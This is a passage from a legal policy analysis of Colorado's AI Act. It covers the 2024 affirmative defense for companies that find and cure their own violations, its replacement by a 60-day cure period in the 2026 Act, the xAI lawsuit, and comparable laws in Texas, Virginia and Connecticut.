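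More disclosure does not necessarily reduce pollution. Studies of the policy suggest that it does not improve compliance rates, according to an EPA summary of research the agency funded. Economists who followed hazardous waste generators in Michigan also found that auditing had no significant long-run effect on their compliance.

These findings apply only partly to Colorado. The studies mostly count disclosures, and Colorado's defense did not depend on disclosure, though the separate reporting duty still covered discrimination. If fear of disclosure keeps serious violations out of the EPA's figures, Colorado's defense might have encouraged more companies to look for violations, but the public would have heard less about what they found.

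The threat of enforcement, however, was weaker in Colorado than in environmental law. The EPA and state agencies inspect factories and can measure what they discharge. Colorado's attorney general had no comparable program for hiring software, and consumer groups were asking for more enforcement money before the Act had taken effect. Some researchers link self-reporting to recent inspections. If they are right, the defense would have changed little for companies that did not expect to be sued. The environmental record best supports the prediction that companies would have used the defense mainly for missing assessments and notices, and seldom for discrimination.

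### Harm that nobody can undo

A defense built on cure helps the company and the person harmed least when the harm cannot be undone. Suppose a landlord's screening tool wrongly rejects a family and another family moves into the apartment, or a clinic's system wrongly refuses a patient an early appointment and the disease spreads. The landlord or the clinic can correct its system, apologize and pay compensation, but neither can put the person back where they would have been.

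The legislature recognized elsewhere in the bill that some violations might be impossible to cure. Under the temporary notice period in the introduced version of the Colorado General Assembly's *SB24-205* (2024), a company would have received 60 days to cure a violation only if the attorney general or district attorney decided that a cure was possible. The defense never contained such a test, so a court would have had to decide how the cure requirement applied to a violation that could not be cured.

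If the court had held that repairing the system was enough, the clinic would have escaped all liability under the Act for harm it could not repair. If it had held that the violation could not be cured, the clinic would have had no defense however hard it had looked for faults, and other clinics would have had less reason to look for the most serious ones. Treating compensation as a cure would have been a reasonable compromise, but the Act did not specify how much was enough or who should set the amount.

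The EPA's policy excludes violations that cause serious actual harm. The exclusion can be defended because a company still has reasons to look for violations even when it cannot be fully excused for them. Each additional patient the clinic's system wrongly refused could have been another violation, so finding the fault early would have limited the total. And since the Act set only a maximum penalty, a court could have ordered much less from a clinic that had found its own mistake and stopped.

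## The delay, the repeal and the cure period that replaced the defense

Colorado spent two years trying to rewrite the 2024 Act before any company could need the defense. Rice notes that Governor Polis signed the Act with reservations about its effect on innovation. Companies originally had until February 1, 2026 to comply. The legislature's AI task force heard business groups propose a warning period before any suit, but it reported in February 2025 without agreement on one. Amendments failed in the regular session that spring. In a special session in August 2025, legislators passed Senate Bill 25B-004, which in its final form only moved the compliance date to June 30, 2026 and left the conditions of the defense unchanged.

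Polis then convened a working group to draft a replacement, according to DCI Consulting's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*. Senator Robert Rodriguez, the sponsor of the 2024 Act, put most of the group's proposals into Senate Bill 26-189 and introduced it on May 1, 2026. The Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's bill page, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on May 14.

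The bill left out the defense and the rebuttable presumption from the start. It also left out the duty of reasonable care, the risk management program, the impact assessment and the duty to report discrimination. Those omissions explain much of why the defense disappeared, because companies have less need for a defense when the law no longer requires reasonable care. Legislators could still have kept a defense for companies that find and fix their own missing notices, but they chose a 60-day cure period instead.

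### Whether the 2024 Act ever took effect

On April 9, 2026, before Rodriguez introduced the bill, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the 2024 Act on free speech and other constitutional grounds. xAI argued that the Act's rules on algorithmic discrimination would force developers to change their models' outputs to fit viewpoints the state preferred, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). The US Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later.

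Attorney General Phil Weiser said in a joint motion, quoted by StateScoop, that he did not intend to enforce the Act, or any replacement, "until after the rulemaking process has concluded". The court issued an order to that effect on April 27.

The 2024 Act has been in force since June 30, 2026, and it remains in force, with its defense, through December 31. The 2025 delay set that start date, and the 2026 Act did not change it. Under section 5 of the 2026 Act, the repeal takes effect on January 1, 2027. A few provisions of the 2026 Act took effect as soon as Polis signed it, but none of them affects the defense. Some law firms have since written that the 2024 Act never takes effect, but that conflicts with the dates in the statutes.

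The attorney general's August draft rules support this reading. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) relies partly on the rulemaking power in section 6-1-1707 "as enacted by SB24-205", which would make little sense if the 2024 text were no longer law.

The department may have wanted the old power because of a probable drafting error. The 2026 Act contains a general rulemaking power in section 6-1-1706(5), but the list of provisions that took effect immediately names section 6-1-1706(6) instead. Subsection (6) concerns adding parties to lawsuits, which nobody needed urgently in May. The narrower powers to make rules on disclosures and consumer rights did take effect immediately.

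The court order keeps the 2024 Act from having any practical force. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars the attorney general from starting enforcement or an investigation over any violation of the 2024 Act, or of any replacement from the 2026 session, that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The injunction would block the law while the case continues. xAI does not have to request it until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules.

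The order is not limited to xAI, and Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) also describes it as protecting companies generally. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, however, describes the attorney general as agreeing not to enforce the Act against xAI. The order's protection depends on when the violation occurred, not when the suit is filed. As long as the order stands, the attorney general cannot wait for the ruling and then sue an employer over something it did in September 2026.

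Zweifel-Keegan is right that Colorado never implemented the 2024 Act, but the Act did take effect. That could matter to a vendor whose contracts promise compliance with all applicable law, since a customer might hold it to that promise for the second half of 2026. It hardly matters for the defense, which applied only in a suit by the attorney general, because he could not bring one during the six months the defense was law.

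### How the 60-day cure period works

The cure period in the 2026 Act is in section 6-1-1706(3), the same subsection that held the defense. Before bringing an enforcement action, the attorney general must send the developer or deployer a notice of violation if he considers a cure possible. The company then has 60 days from receiving the notice to cure the violation, and he may sue if it fails to do so. The Act does not expressly bar a suit against a company that cures in time, but the cure period would be pointless if he could still sue.

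If the attorney general decides that no cure is possible, he can sue immediately. The Act gives no test for that decision and, like the 2024 Act, does not define "cure". It also does not require him to explain in the notice what the company should do, a requirement the three business associations had proposed in 2024.

This vagueness should cause less trouble than before, because a company can perform most of the remaining duties late. A deployer must tell people that it uses an automated system in decisions about them. After an adverse decision, it has 30 days to explain the system's role, and the person can then ask for help correcting wrong data and for human review where that is commercially reasonable. Developers must give deployers documentation. Both must keep records for at least three years, and a violation of this duty may be impossible to cure, since a company that has deleted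 its records may be unable to recreate them.

The attorney general does not have to give a company a cure period if he "finds and can demonstrate" that it violated the Act knowingly or repeatedly. He bears this burden, whereas the company had to prove every part of the old defense.

"Repeatedly" could cover violations that all come from one mistake. Suppose the Denver employer rejects 240 of its 400 applicants and, because of a single error in its email system, sends none of them the required explanation. Colorado's penalty rules count a separate violation for each consumer, so the theoretical maximum penalty is $4.8 million. If the attorney general counts the same way when he decides whether violations are repeated, the employer has 240 violations and no right to cure. Denying a cure for one software error would be strange, and a court would probably read the word more narrowly, but the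 text does not settle the point.

The word "knowingly" creates a different problem for companies that check their own systems. Suppose the employer finds the email error in March. If it immediately sends the 240 explanations and fixes the system, the attorney general will have little left to ask for. If it leaves the error alone until his notice arrives in June, every explanation it failed to send after March is arguably a knowing violation, and he could sue over those without first offering a chance to cure them. An employer that had never checked would have had 60 days to cure all of them.

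It is reasonable to treat a company more harshly if it ignores a known fault, but the exception gives companies one more reason to wait for a notice instead of checking for faults.

The Act has a separate rule for violations that come to light during an enforcement action. If the company cures one within 60 days of written notice, the court may treat the cure as a mitigating factor when it sets penalties. The court does not have to reduce the penalties, and the company remains liable.

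From January 2028, the attorney general must report to the legislature each year on how the system is working. The reports have to give separate figures for developers and deployers on:

- suits filed and suits completed;
- cure periods offered, and those that companies failed to meet;
- violations for which he considered a cure impossible.

The attorney general's reports do not have to include how anyone discovered the violations, or how often he withheld a cure period because a violation was knowing or repeated. Legislators will be able to see how many companies accepted the chance to cure, but not whether any had been looking for problems beforehand.

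The whole subsection, including the reporting duty, expires on January 1, 2030, so the legislature will receive only two of these reports, in January 2028 and January 2029, before it has to decide whether to keep the cure period. The expiry date seems to have been added after the bill was introduced. The Colorado General Assembly's summary of the introduced bill describes the 60-day period without an end date, while its summary of the enacted version limits the period to actions before 2030. Neither summary explains what happens to a company that receives a notice in December 2029 and still has a month left to cure when the subsection expires. If the legislature does nothing, companies sued after the expiry date will have no cure period and no affirmative defense like the one in the 2024 act.

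### What changed between the defense and the cure period

| | 2024 defense | 2026 cure period |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to find the violation | The company, through encouraged feedback, adversarial testing or internal review | Anyone; the period begins with the attorney general's notice |
| Who decides whether it applies | Ordinarily a court, on the company's proof | The attorney general decides whether a cure is possible |
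| Deadline for the cure | None | 60 days from receipt of the notice |
| Credit for testing | One way to meet the discovery condition | None |
| Credit for following a framework | Required | None |
| Knowing or repeated violations | Not expressly excluded | No right to a cure period |
| When it helps | After the attorney general sues | Before he sues |
| Expiry | None | January 1, 2030 |

A company can use the cure period whether or not it follows the NIST AI RMF or tests its software, which makes the new provision much easier to use than the old defense, especially for small businesses. The employer that learned of its fault from a newspaper, and so probably had no defense under the 2024 Act, could now cure a missing notice.

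The cure period does not address the most important problem in the earlier example, that the tool marked down older applicants. Under the 2026 Act, a biased tool is not in itself a violation, so the attorney general has no grounds to send a notice. The applicants would have to rely on existing discrimination law. The Act confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable under that law, divides fault between them, and provides that compliance with the Act is no defense. The 90-day reporting duty is also gone, so an employer that finds such a bias in its own tests does not have to tell the attorney general.

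Companies may receive few notices. For fiscal year 2026–27, the Act gives the Department of Law $46,190, on the assumption that it will need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. The department has other consumer protection staff, but such a small appropriation suggests that the state doesn't plan to search for missing disclosures. The department will probably depend heavily on complaints, and people may complain about an explanation they never received only if they know they should have received one.

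### The rules and the lawsuit in late 2026

The attorney general could still clarify the cure period by rule. The August draft does not define "cure", "knowingly" or "repeatedly", although it defines many less important terms. The department issued a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. It must adopt the rules on disclosures and consumer rights by January 1, 2027, but rules on cure are optional.

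In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for obligations under the rules to start at least a year after publication. If the attorney general lacks the authority to grant this delay, the Chamber wants a notice-and-cure rule under which "knowing" and "repeated" refer to systemic or uncorrected failures rather than isolated errors. Such a rule would protect the employer with the broken email system, as long as "systemic" did not cover a single error that affected everyone. Consumer groups took the opposite side at the hearing, and EPIC and two allied organizations asked for stronger rules.

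According to Crenshaw, Weiser promised in the cover letter to the October draft to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies come into compliance. The Chamber objects that the promise is not binding, which is a fair point, particularly as Weiser leaves office in January 2027 and his successor may have other priorities.

Companies have no right to cure knowing violations, and an intentional violation is ordinarily a knowing one. If the office acts as promised in the letter, its first cases will therefore mostly be ones in which it doesn't have to offer a cure period, and it will give little attention to the honest mistakes for which the legislature designed the period. The January 2028 report could then show few cure periods even if companies are making many mistakes.

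For the first weeks of 2027, the court order gives companies firmer protection than the letter. The order covers replacement legislation from the 2026 session, so it also applies to the 2026 Act. If Colorado adopts its rules on January 1, xAI has until January 29 to ask for an injunction, and the protection would then probably last into February or longer. Companies still have to comply from January 1, but the attorney general could not pursue them for violations during that time.

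It is less clear what xAI will ask the court to block. Its main reported objection was to the rules on algorithmic discrimination, which the 2026 Act drops. The order allows for an amended complaint, and xAI could challenge the new disclosure duties instead. If xAI abandoned the suit, the court would never issue the ruling that ends the protection and would presumably have to lift the order itself.

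### Texas, Virginia and Connecticut

Texas protects companies in both ways under House Bill 149, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The attorney general must give a company written notice and 60 days to cure before suing. To avoid the suit, the company must cure the violation, send a written statement with supporting documents, and change its internal policies as needed to prevent another violation. Colorado's 2026 Act does not expressly require any of that evidence.

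The Texas law also has a defense much like Colorado's old one. A defendant is not liable if it discovers the violation through feedback, testing, state agency guidelines or an internal review. Only a company that relies on internal review has to follow a risk framework, and substantial compliance is enough. The framework can be NIST's generative AI profile, which accompanies the NIST AI RMF, or another recognized framework. Feedback from anyone who believes a violation has occurred counts, even if the company did not invite it. A company could therefore use the Texas defense after learning of a violation in a letter from a rejected applicant's lawyer, which would probably have ruled out the Colorado defense.

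The discovery provision in Texas does not itself require a cure. Read literally, it would excuse a company that found a violation by testing, ignored the attorney general's notice for 60 days and then cited the test as its defense. Colorado's Senate passed a defense with the same gap in May 2024, and the House closed it within days. A Texas court may well avoid excusing such a company. The situation should also be rare, because the Texas ban on discrimination covers only intentional discrimination, which companies rarely need adversarial testing to discover.

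Virginia's House Bill 2094 would have required more. A company could have found the violation by red teaming or any other method, but it would have had 45 days from discovery to cure it, notify the attorney general and provide evidence that it had mitigated the harm. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill in March 2025.

Connecticut's Senate Bill 2 of 2024, which was closely related to Colorado's bill, combined a recognized framework with similar duties and a 60-day limit. It passed the state Senate, but the House never voted on it. Connecticut has since enacted a different kind of protection for workers in its CART Act, which requires employers to disclose in layoff notices whether AI was involved, starting October 1, 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

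The Virginia and Connecticut bills kept the deadline and the proof of mitigation that Colorado dropped as conditions in 2024. Under either bill, the Denver employer could not have been confident of a defense if it had repaired its tool but left the 140 rejections in place. It would have had to show the attorney general what it had done for the people the tool had wrongly rejected.
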